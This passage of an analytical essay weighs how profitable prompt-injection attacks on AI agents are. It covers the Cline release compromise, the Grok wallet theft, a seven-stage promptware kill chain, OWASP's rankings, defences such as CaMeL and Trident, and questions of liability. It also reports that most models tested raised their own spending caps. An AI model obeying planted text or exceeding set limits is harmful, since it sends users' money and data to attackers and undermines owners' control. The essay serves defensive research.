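| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses the old npm credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline |

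The break-in therefore probably came before Khan published his article, and the credential was misused eight days after publication. The article is unlikely to have given the intruder the idea. However, other researchers had already described the general type of flaw, and Khan had released a cache-tampering tool that he suspects the intruder used. Cline could have closed the route about a month before the first signs of tampering if it had acted on Khan's private report.

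Khan tested the attack on his own copy of the project, using Claude Opus 4.5, and the model complied every time. In Gray Swan's 2026 competition, only 0.5% of attempts against the same model had succeeded. A model that resists nearly every request that looks harmful can still comply with one like Khan's, which looked like a routine technical step. The harmful part was in a program that Claude would run without reading it first.

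The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline's command-line tool is normally downloaded around 90,000 times a week, or about 4,300 times in eight hours, so the intruder seems to have reached the tool's usual users without having to attract any. Some downloads come from automated systems, so the number of people affected was probably lower. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the far more popular version of Cline that works inside code editors was not involved.

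The intruder's only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, the open-source agent, on the user's computer. OpenClaw is legitimate software, Cline found no sign that anyone's data had been taken, and no profit is evident. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) concludes that the release looks like a proof of concept. If the person who emailed Khan was also the intruder, he warned a security researcher a week before acting, which a thief would have good reason to avoid.

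The same access could have delivered a program that steals passwords. At an illustrative $10 per download, that would have earned the intruder $40,000. Even without such a theft, Cline's staff had to audit every version published over eight weeks, replace the credentials and rebuild the release process.

SafeDep points out that nobody has publicly confirmed how the intruder obtained the credential. Prompt injection is the most likely explanation, because that route was open and the cache failures are consistent with it.

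### What injection contributed to the losses

In a third case, AI contributed to harm on a larger scale. Between late December 2025 and January 2026, attackers used Claude and other AI tools to explore the networks of Mexican government agencies and develop exploits. The breach exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data, according to Claw Times (2026), which summarises a review of incidents by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. The attackers were using Claude themselves rather than hijacking someone else's agent, so any manipulation of it would have been a jailbreak.

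| | Grok wallet | Cline release | Mexican agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's takings | About $35,000, if 80% came back | None known | Unknown |
| Victims' loss | The same sum, plus a temporary fall in the token's price | Staff time and unwanted software | Exposure of tax and voter data |
| Part played by injection | Produced the payment order | Probably gave the intruder his way in | None |
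| Part played by excessive permissions | Let a public post send a large sum to a new recipient | Let a stranger's text reach a shell, and the shell reach publishing credentials | Not the main cause, since the attackers directed the tools themselves |

The first two cases are weak evidence that attacks on agents already pay well. One attacker made perhaps $35,000 and lost his anonymity. The other apparently had access worth much more to a criminal and earned nothing from it. Both cases do support the claim that damage grows with permissions. If Grok had lacked a wallet and the bug-sorting agent had lacked a shell, the attacks could only have made Grok publish a strange sentence and the other agent mislabel a bug.

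### Demonstrations that look like incidents

Lists of incidents can make attacks on agents seem far more common. In January 2026, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, analysed 36 "studies and real-world incidents" from the previous three years. They argue that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malware, which they call *promptware*, and they divide an attack into seven stages:

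1. The planted text enters the model's context.
2. It overcomes the model's refusals, as a jailbreak does.
3. It finds out which tools and data are available.
4. It stores itself in the agent's memory or in a document that the agent will read again.
5. It fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. It spreads to other agents, programs or people.
7. It does the intended harm, such as stealing data.

An attack may skip stages, and none of the 36 went through more than five.

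| Period | Cases | Cases with four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 |

The abstract refers to "at least twenty-one" attacks with four or more stages, but the individual cases add up to 22. All 22 were demonstrations by researchers, so none was a real criminal attack. One team built an email worm and tested it on AI assistants, and another used a calendar invitation to take control of devices in a smart home.

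The only case in the collection with a stated financial loss is a three-stage attack from November 2024, in which somebody persuaded an agent called Freysa to release $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Brodt and colleagues call this a heist and the first real financial impact of promptware. But Freysa was a public game in which players paid a fee for each attempt to talk the agent into releasing its prize fund, and most of the fund came from those fees.

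The table therefore shows growth in what researchers demonstrate. Even that growth is uncertain, because the samples are small and the share of cases with at least four stages rose only from 58% to 71% between the last two periods. The Cline attack, which came too late for the collection, might have been the first real attack to qualify, although its later stages used conventional hacking rather than planted text.

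The demonstrations are relevant, though, to what future attacks might cost. If planted text copies itself into outgoing messages, one successful injection can reach many victims, which raises R in the formula without raising C. Storing the text in an agent's memory similarly gives the attacker several chances to profit from one hijack. In another demonstration, researchers found they could get customer data out of a Salesforce agent by spending $5 on an expired web domain that the system still trusted.

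### How a theft becomes a database entry

Public databases of AI incidents are meant to record real harm, but they depend heavily on news coverage. The AI Incident Database's entry for the Grok theft, *Incident 1556* (2026), rests on two articles, one valuing the tokens at $200,000 and the other at $150,000. The entry's headline uses the higher figure. Its description says that "linked funds were later returned or converted", which leaves unclear what the thief kept.

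The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports automatically and uses AI to summarise and classify them. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* values the stolen cryptocurrency at $150,000–200,000 in one paragraph and $155,000–180,000 in the next, and does not mention any money being returned. For the payment scams that Zscaler documented, the monitor recorded losses that Zscaler never reported.

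The entry for Cline, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), is better supported, including by statements from both Khan and the company. It counts as one incident, as does the Grok theft, although the Grok theft made a five-figure profit and the Cline attack made none. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how much attackers earn.

Incident databases also record the number of hijacks but not the number of agents in use, so they can't be used to calculate the risk per agent. If recorded hijacks doubled in a year while the number of agents rose tenfold, that risk would have fallen by 80%, though an attacker's total income could still have grown.

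### The puzzle in OWASP's ranking

OWASP publishes a widely used list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models. In the August 2026 edition, security practitioners voted prompt injection first, as they had in earlier editions. For the first time, OWASP also compared the vote with a large collection of incidents. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten by incident counts alone, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026).

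The collection contained 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. That weighting alone doesn't explain why prompt injection stayed first. If first place earned ten points, second place nine and anything outside the top ten none, prompt injection would score 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5, while a risk that came second in both the vote and the data would score 9. To stay first under OWASP's actual method, prompt injection must have won the vote by a wide margin or benefited from a further judgement about how to read the data.

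OWASP judged its low count misleading. It attributed the count to a "defense effect", in which "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the risk remains high, but companies pay for it in security spending rather than in stolen money.

A simpler reason the vote and the data might differ is that they measure different things. According to Respan (2026), the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI. Vulnerability databases list flaws whether or not a criminal has ever used them, and a database of harm includes accidents that involve no attacker, so the 6,639 classified incidents can't all be counted as attacks.

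This matters most for misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom and the incident data near the top. A model can misinform people whenever it makes a mistake, while prompt injection requires an attacker. Practitioners may also have voted based on how bad an incident could be. If wrong answers caused 100 incidents a year at $1,000 each and prompt injection caused one at $1 million, prompt injection would be 100 times rarer but cost ten times as much in total. It would then make sense to rank prompt injection first, even if nobody had spent anything on defence.

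### Do defences explain the low count?

The Grok theft gives OWASP's explanation some support, because it happened after Bankr dropped a rule that would have stopped it. When a company keeps such a rule, the theft is prevented and incident databases have nothing to record. Quick fixes, like those made to most products on Willison's list, can also keep incidents out of the databases if they come before a criminal finds the flaw.

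But if defences were the main reason for the low count, there should be many incidents at companies that neglect them. Cline left a shell exposed to text from strangers for seven weeks, and other developers had made the same mistake. The AI Now Institute's demonstration worked against two leading coding agents in their standard form. If there were many determined attackers, so many openings should have led to more victims.

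OWASP's own results also cast doubt on the idea that defences keep the count of prompt injection incidents low. Practitioners ranked the disclosure of sensitive information second, and the incident data matched their vote. Companies also spend a great deal on preventing leaks, so defences should have lowered that count too. The effect may be stronger for prompt injection, but OWASP would need figures on spending or blocked attacks to show this.

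Invicti, which sells security software, goes further than OWASP and concludes that low incident counts "mean the defenses are working". Counts would also be low if nobody were attacking. And if a high count were treated as evidence of danger and a low count as evidence of good defence, no count could lower the ranking.

### Attacks that go unreported or under another name

Both documented attacks took place in unusually public settings. Anyone could see the transfer of Grok's tokens on a blockchain, a public record of cryptocurrency payments, and security companies routinely inspect new packages on npm. An attacker who copies a mailbox leaves no trace that outsiders can see. The owner may never learn of it, or may blame a later theft on phishing. If victims noticed one in ten of 1,000 hijacks, and one in ten of those became public, the databases would contain ten.

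Companies have reasons to keep quiet, too. Cline left Khan's report unanswered for 39 days and responded only when he published it. Few laws require a company to announce that someone has hijacked its agent. A European reporting duty took effect in September 2026, but *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as "aimed elsewhere".

Under-reporting better explains why there are few recorded thefts of data than why there are few of money, because people usually notice when a large payment leaves their account. But they may report it to their bank as ordinary card fraud, and nobody may ask whether an agent made the payment. Small thefts like Zscaler's $3 licence could go unnoticed.

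Misclassification could hide attacks that people did report. OWASP's "excessive agency" category covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected or manipulated model outputs, and another category covers the disclosure of confidential data. A prompt injection that makes an agent delete files fits the first category, and one that makes it leak a password fits the second, so either attack could be recorded by its result instead of its cause.

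The Cline case shows how easily sorting incidents into categories could hide their cause. Trade press reports called it a "supply chain attack", meaning an attack on software that other people install, and supply chain problems have their own category on OWASP's list. A classifier that had to choose one category could reasonably put Cline there, and Grok's wallet under excessive agency. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP used classifiers to read and sort the records, so if they consistently sorted by result rather than cause, thousands of records could have been affected. Another 1,075 incidents had too little detail to classify. Prompt injections might be over-represented among these, because a victim who sees only a strange payment cannot describe the text that caused it.

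### Too few attackers?

The remaining explanation is that few people are trying to steal through agents. The scans of web pages and email found only a handful of attempts, and Proofpoint saw less criminal interest than security leaders had expected, perhaps because phishing still pays so well.

Scans for planted text provide more direct evidence than OWASP's, because they can detect attempted attacks as well as successful ones. If strong defences were stopping many skilled attacks, researchers running these scans should still find many of them. They have found few, although their scans don't cover everything that agents read.

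These explanations can all be true at once, and defences may also discourage attackers by lowering their expected success rate. On present evidence, a shortage of serious attackers and the practice of classifying incidents by their result explain the low count better than defence alone. This is partly because outsiders can examine traces left by misclassified incidents and attempted attacks, while attacks that companies block or conceal have mostly left none they can examine.

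### Data that would tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Defences work | Many attempts, with most successes against poorly defended agents | Attempts and hijacks per million tasks, with and without safeguards |
| Under-reporting | Many hijacks that no public database contains | Independent audits of randomly chosen agents' activity logs |
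| Misclassification | Many injections filed under leaks, excessive agency or supply chain | A second review of OWASP's records, with separate fields for cause and result |
| Few attackers | Few serious attempts even against undefended agents | Decoy agents with weak defences and small payment accounts |

Reviewing OWASP's records would be the cheapest test. If reviewers read 400 randomly chosen incidents and found that prompt injection had caused 10% of them, the true share would probably lie between 7% and 13%. That estimate would be precise enough to tell whether misclassification matters, but the review would still miss unreported incidents.

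Decoy agents could help show whether incident counts are low because defences work or because few attackers try. Researchers would run pairs of agents that read the same web pages and email, one with a current model and full safeguards, the other with an older model that is easy to fool. If the weak agents were hijacked 50 times and the protected ones once, the defences would have prevented 98% of hijacks. If neither group were hijacked, there would have been little for the defences to prevent.

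A test of useful size seems feasible. If 1,000 weak agents each read 100 random web pages a day for 30 days, they would read 3 million pages. At the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found, about 24 of those pages would contain planted text, most of it harmless. If no agent lost money and the pages were independent, researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than one page in a million causes a theft from such an agent.

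Sending decoy agents only to random pages would underestimate the danger from criminals who push their sites up the search results, so the decoys would also need to shop, look for software and answer email as real agents do. They would still miss most targeted attacks, because a decoy has no wealthy owner to attract them. The best evidence of targeted attacks would come from banks and insurers, if they asked every fraud victim whether an agent had made the payment, and if they kept a copy of what the agent had read beforehand.

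## Defences, liability and insurance: what lowers the attacker's return

Defenders can make attacks on agents less profitable by changing any term in the attacker's profit formula. Most research concerns the attack's success rate, but a limit on payments or a quick refund can cut the attacker's income just as much.

| Term | Defences that change it | Who can usually apply them |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (p) | Training, filters, keeping untrusted text away from the agent's planning | Developer |
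| Share of agents with the right tool (q) | Granting fewer tools | User or employer |
| Takings per hijack (V) | Spending caps, approved recipients, approval of each payment | User, developer or bank |
| Share recovered (r) | Delayed or reversible payments | Bank or payment company |
| Cost of the attack (C) | Decoys, quick detection and repair | Security teams |
| Expected penalty | Tracing the money, prosecution | Banks and police |

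In the first column of the earlier worked example, the attacker hijacks five agents, keeps $100 from each and makes $350 after costs of $150. Halving the success rate would reduce his profit to $100, as would halving what he can take from each agent or raising the share that victims recover from 50% to 75%. If defenders did all three, he would keep only $62.50 and lose $87.50 after costs. Three mediocre defences can therefore make a small attack unprofitable. An attacker who reaches ten times as many agents that can make payments would still make $475 despite all three.

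### Training and filters

To harden a model, developers often run an automated attack tool against it, keep the attacks that work and retrain the model on them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a larger collection of attacks does not always give better protection. Researchers at three universities ran two attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. They then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. The most effective new attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in at most 11.

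The researchers had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already succeeded in them against the untrained model, so training had probably improved both copies. The gap of eight tasks between the copies could be chance, although the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups tested.

The researchers think that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that its task is already finished, it reuses the trick in new words. RL-Hammer, for example, passed its own check for variety partly by changing capital letters. A model trained against such a tool learns to resist thousands of versions of a few attacks. The researchers' alternative, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who revised their texts about 250 times still succeeded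 in up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

Other training methods have also improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI withheld whole scenarios and classes of attack when it trained GPT-5.6 against its automated attacker, and *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the model learned to resist much harder attacks than those it had trained on. *SecPO* (2026) found that unfamiliar attacks on Qwen3.6-27B succeeded much less often after training, while the model still completed 43 of 60 ordinary tasks, as many as before.

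A persistent attacker can still get through. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget. The attacks came from another copy of the same model.

Filters that look for suspicious text have similar limits. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, a widely available detector. It caught 326 of 935 planted instructions and none of 108 attacks that used false data instead. Attackers can also learn to evade a filter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a defence for GPT-5 Mini that stopped every attack in a fixed set but failed against 69% of attacks that a program could revise.

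A filter is more reliable if it checks what leaves the system and does not depend on a model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups for protecting secrets given to a model. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each answer before delivery, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. But a program can search for a known password much more easily than it can recognise every payment an owner would not want.

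### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, proposed CaMeL, which restricts an agent's actions whatever the model believes. It develops an idea of Willison's, to divide the work between a model that makes decisions and a model that reads untrusted text. Suppose a man asks his agent to pay his plumber's latest invoice:

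1. The planning model sees the man's request and a description of the available tools, but none of his email. It writes a short program that will find the plumber's latest message, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the message.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns the amount and account number.
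4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before it pays, it checks this record against a security policy, which might allow payments only to accounts the man has used before.

If the message contains a hidden instruction to forward his inbox, the agent cannot carry it out, because the program has no step for forwarding and the model that read the instruction cannot add one. A false account number is harder to stop. The program already includes a payment, so only the policy in the fourth step can keep the money from going to the wrong account.

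CaMeL protects the choice of actions better than the data those actions use. When *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* tested false data on GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without CaMeL and 23.1% with it. Some of the planted text imitated the markers that separate pieces of data, so the model reading it extracted the wrong values.

A team of agents can also undo the separation. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection and asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent fetched the applicants' details, which contained a planted instruction. A second put the summary into its request to the third, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted. The third agent then also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

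Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0% with the fix.

The main drawback of CaMeL is that the agent completes fewer tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests showed much larger drops. According to *Trident* (2026), CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed from 82.5% to 42.3% with GPT-4.1 and from 86.6% to 46.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

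Much of the loss seems to come from the security policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran CaMeL on 21 tasks involving the workplace chat service Slack. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 6 tasks with the policies and 16 without them, while GPT-5.4 completed 5 with them and 17 without. But removing the policies also removes the check that could stop a payment to a false account.

Even without policies, CaMeL reduces performance because the planner must write its program before seeing the data. Across 112 industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found an average loss of 21.6 percentage points for five models, but only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models may therefore reduce this loss, but even they cannot plan for a request such as "do what the caterer's email asks" until something has read the email.

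### Trident: letting the data change the plan

*Trident* was designed for such requests. It splits the agent into three models: one plans, one reads untrusted text, and one, which receives only trusted input, writes security policies. Software outside the models checks everything they produce.

For example, a user might ask an agent to deal with a caterer's email about an event. The planner has no access to the email, but it can query the reader using questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the email contains an invoice. It can then add a payment to its plan. The policy permits one payment of up to $5,000 and takes the account number from the company's own supplier records, so a false account number in the email has no effect. The email can still influence which supplier the agent pays, but an outsider gains nothing from a payment to somebody else.

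Trident also measures how much the untrusted text can influence the agent. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so after three such answers an attacker could have steered the agent to at most 2³ = 8 different sequences of actions. An administrator can set two budgets, β for answers and σ for feedback such as refused actions. The number of possible sequences then cannot exceed:

2^(β + σ)

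The researchers proved this limit and checked the proof by computer, but the limit is loose in practice. A typical run on their main test used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone, and even 19 bits allow more than 500,000 possibilities. The researchers also set the budgets too high to affect their main results, so the protection they measured came from hiding the text, restricting payments and asking the user.

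They compared the designs on AgentDojo and on ReplanInject, their own set of 45 tasks. In nearly all of the ReplanInject tasks, part of the plan depends on untrusted content.

| Model and defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate per ReplanInject run | Cost per AgentDojo task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, none | 82.5% | 20.2% | 68.1% | $0.012 |
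| GPT-4.1, CaMeL | 42.3% | 9.8% | 0% | $0.034 |
| GPT-4.1, Trident | 68.0% | 54.2% | 0–4.1% | $0.119 |
| Sonnet 4.5, none | 86.6% | 58.9% | 12.9% | $0.053 |
| Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL | 46.4% | 8.8% | 0% | $0.076 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Trident | 79.4% | 64.4% | 0–3.4% | $0.144 |

Trident's lower attack rate applies if the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's action, and the higher rate applies if the user approves every request. An adaptive attack raised the higher rate to 10.0% with GPT-4.1.

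Trident is the strongest of these successors on tasks that need replanning, but when the content decides which actions to take and how many, it completed only 22% to 41% of tasks under attack, depending on the model. With Sonnet 4.5, a rival design called FIDES completed 75.2% of ReplanInject tasks when it could ask the user for approval, more than Trident did. However, FIDES needed more approvals than Trident, and 6.0% of attacks succeeded if the user granted them all.

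Whether Trident is worth its price depends on how likely a hijack is and how much it would cost. With GPT-4.1, Trident adds about 11 cents to an AgentDojo task. If a hijack costs the owner $200, Trident is worth buying only if more than one task in about 1,900 would otherwise end in a hijack. If each task that Trident fails to complete also costs the owner $1 of time, the threshold rises to about one in 800. The risk may be much smaller for an agent that reads ordinary web pages, where planted text is rare and mostly harmless. For an agent that handles $88,000 invoices, preventing one theft in 800,000 tasks would cover the 11 cents per task.

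### Permissions, approvals and delays

A company can limit V without knowing how to stop prompt injection. Coker reported that OWASP advises designers to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict its tools and permissions accordingly. A cap works only if the agent cannot raise it, and nine of ten models raised it in the experiment with emailed codes.

Approvals also need protection from the agent. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) proposed a design in which only a separate program can send emails or make payments. The program ties each approval to an exact request, including the recipient, and accepts it only once. If a hijacked agent gets approval to email an invoice to an employee and then substitutes an outsider's address, the program does not send it. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, the full system, which also hides sensitive data from the agent,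 reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%. The agent completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 68 without the defence.

People who must approve too many actions may stop reading the requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can create an illusion of oversight. Trident asked for approval about once per attacked ReplanInject task, and fewer than one request in ten showed the attacker's action. If users approved 10% of those dangerous requests, attacks would succeed in at most 0.6% of runs. But users might approve far more after weeks of harmless requests.

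Delay gives the owner or bank time to notice a mistake. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that holds risky actions before they take effect. On open-ended tasks, it reduced successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%. When no attack was present, the agent completed 51.7% of tasks with the system and 53.3% without it. Tasks that continued past one held action retained 90% of their usefulness, but those that continued past two or more retained only 62%.

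A bank could apply the same idea to an agent's first payment to a new recipient. This would protect a $5,000 transfer better than a payment as small as Zscaler's $3 licence. Tracing the recipient can help after a payment has gone through, as it reportedly did in the Grok case.

### Decoys for attackers' agents

Agents that criminals use to break into computer systems have the same weakness as other agents, because they also read untrusted content. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports an October test of decoys against seven models on Amazon's cloud service. Each attacking agent started with limited access and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. Tracebit compared an ordinary set of tripwires with the same set plus nine kinds of deception.

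| | Tripwires only | With all nine deceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached at least one objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Average objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Spending on models per objective | $1.33 | $31.10 |

The number of completed objectives fell by 91%, and the model cost of each one rose 23-fold, though the cost figures cover six of the seven models. One effective decoy was a fake security report that described the real targets as traps. On its own, it reduced the number of runs that reached an objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 for four of the models. Another decoy encouraged agents to waste time cracking encrypted files. GLM-5.3 then took almost eight times as long to reach its first objective, but it still reached one in all ten runs.

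Some of the deceptions try to influence the agent's behaviour directly, much as a prompt injection does, while the false report works more like fabricated news. An earlier version, discussed in Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026), used text likely to trigger the attacking model's safety refusals. A criminal could avoid this by using a model without refusals.

The higher cost will not deter everyone, since $31.10 is little to pay for access to a valuable company account. Preventing most attackers from reaching any objective matters more. But OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in eight of ten runs, and Tracebit, which sells decoys, says that more capable models are harder to deceive. Attackers can also tell their agents how to recognise decoys. In *Rouxii* (2026), an AI attacker correctly identified decoy systems 19% of the time without help and 97% of the time when its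 instructions explained what to look for.

These decoys protect companies from people who attack with agents. They do little for someone whose shopping agent reads a malicious web page.

### Who has a reason to pay for safety?

A developer may not use an effective defence if other people would suffer the losses. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad technology. One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security.

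Suppose a safeguard would cost an agent's developer $1 million a year in computing and lost sales, and prevent $5 million of losses. It is worth having overall, but if users and their banks bear 90% of the losses, the developer saves only $500,000 and has a financial reason to leave it out. Approval requests create the same conflict, because they make an agent less convenient even for users who never encounter an attack.

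The person who sets an agent's permissions can also expose others to attacks. Cline's maintainers chose the permissions for their bug-sorting agent, but they bore only part of the harm from the attack, and their users received the unauthorised software.

Developers also lose customers if their agents become known for losing money, and they do pay for security research, training and bug bounties. Reputation is a weaker incentive when victims blame the bank or cannot tell that an agent caused the loss. Users have less reason to limit what their agents can spend if they know the developer will cover every theft.

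### Who pays when a hijacked agent pays?

Existing payment law protects consumers well when a stranger uses their account without permission. The main limits on what a consumer can lose are:

| Payment | Consumer's usual maximum share | When the consumer can lose more |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card or electronic transfer (Regulation E) | $50 if reported within two business days, otherwise $500 | Further thefts after 60 days without reporting those on a statement |
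| US credit card (Truth in Lending Act) | $50 | Use by someone with actual or apparent authority |
| UK payment account or card (Payment Services Regulations 2017) | £35 | Fraud or gross negligence by the consumer |
| EU payment account or card (second Payment Services Directive) | €50 | Fraud or gross negligence by the consumer |

EU legislators provisionally agreed in November 2025 to replace much of their directive with a new regulation. If a thief uses a card number revealed by a hijacked agent, these protections should apply as they would after any other theft of card details.

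Liability is less clear when the agent makes the payment itself. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives another person access to her account is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority she gave, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The rule predates AI agents that strangers can redirect by leaving text on a web page, but a bank could argue by analogy that she is liable for a hijacked agent's payments. She could reply that the agent is software, not a person, and that the thief who caused the payment never had any authority.

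In the UK and EU, the answer would depend largely on whether the user had consented to the payment. If her agreement with the bank lets the agent make purchases of up to $100, does her consent cover a $90 payment that she would have rejected? Requiring her to confirm each payment would make the question easier to answer, but she would lose the convenience she wanted from the agent.

Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks normally split the cost equally. The scheme does not cover card payments or cryptocurrency. It was written for people who are deceived themselves, so it is uncertain whether it would cover a customer whose AI agent was deceived.

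The position under current rules is roughly:

| Event | Who probably bears the loss | How clear is this? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses card details that an agent disclosed | Mainly the bank or the merchant | Largely settled |
| An agent buys goods by card that never arrive | The merchant or its bank, after a successful dispute | Largely settled |
| A hijacked agent sends money from an account it has permission to use | The owner or the bank | Open |
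| A hijacked agent transfers cryptocurrency | Usually the owner, unless someone recovers it | Few refund rights |

Card networks have begun to make agents' purchases easier to identify. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced programmes that replace the card number with a token for a particular agent, which can carry limits set by the cardholder. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, adds signed records of what the user authorised. These systems can prove that a $90 purchase was within the agent's $100 limit, but not, by themselves, that the owner wanted it. They therefore help to settle disputes over the facts without determining who should bear the loss.

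Developers generally limit their liability to users by contract. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025, for example, capped its liability at $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was larger. A customer who had paid $20 a month for a year could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI after a $5,000 theft. Consumer law may override these terms, especially in the UK and EU.

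A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for some destroyed or corrupted data without proving the developer was negligent. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a person whose agent deletes her family photographs may have a stronger claim under it than one whose agent sends $5,000 to a thief.

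### What insurers will cover

Businesses usually have less protection than consumers under payment law, so insurance matters more to them. In January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. General liability policies mainly concern injuries, damaged property and claims such as defamation, so a company that loses money through a hijacked agent would look first to its crime or cyber insurance.

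Crime insurance policies often distinguish between an outsider who breaks into a computer and a fraudster who deceives an employee, with a lower limit for deception. Hijacking an agent resembles both, because the agent has legitimate access, like an employee, but is also a computer system that an outsider manipulated. If a policy covers up to $1 million for a break-in and $100,000 for deception, the insurer would pay for a $500,000 theft in full if it were classified as a break-in, but only $100,000 if it were classified as deception.

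Some insurers explicitly cover security failures caused by AI. Coalition, a cyber insurer, announced such wording in 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, links insurance for agents to an audit against its own standard. If audits lead to lower premiums, a company can save money by limiting its agents' permissions, even before any attack occurs. This would give companies that use agents some of the security incentive that developers may lack.

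Insurers have few confirmed losses from which to set those premiums. They also cannot assume that losses will be independent. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 agents for up to $1,000 each and expects one in 1,000 to be hijacked in a year. It can expect to pay about $100,000. But if most of the agents run on the same model and one text works against 20% of them, it could owe $20 million in a week. Insurers may respond with low limits or exclusions for attacks that affect many customers at once.

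### Should developers bear the loss?

Anderson's cash machine example supports making developers pay for losses. A developer can train the model, choose the default permissions and see attacks across many customers, while an individual user can do little about the model. If developers bore the whole $5 million loss in the earlier example, they would have a reason to buy the $1 million safeguard. They could also spread any remaining loss across their users. Split among 10 million users, even the full $5 million would add only 50 cents a year to each user's bill.

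But the developer does not control everything the agent does. A user may connect an account with a large balance, switch off approvals or install an unsafe tool. Users who can recover every loss may take fewer precautions, and a buyer who regrets a purchase could falsely claim that the agent was hijacked. Developers might also withdraw useful features or restrict them to richer customers. Strict rules could therefore push people towards agents with less protection, such as those they assemble from open-weight models, where there may be no company to claim against.

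These objections are better reasons to divide the loss than to leave it all with the user. A developer could pay for hijacks that occur under its default settings and with the tools it supplies, while a user who removes a clear spending limit could bear the additional loss. Britain's split between sending and receiving banks is a precedent for sharing the cost, although both banks have more control over a transfer than a developer has over the tools its customers install. The cash-machine evidence also comes from a simpler system, in which banks controlled most of the equipment.

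Any such division would require reliable records of what the agent read, which settings were in force and what its owner approved. Developers hold much of this evidence for the agents they host. A user who had to prove a hijack without access to that evidence would be in much the same position as the British bank customers in Anderson's example.
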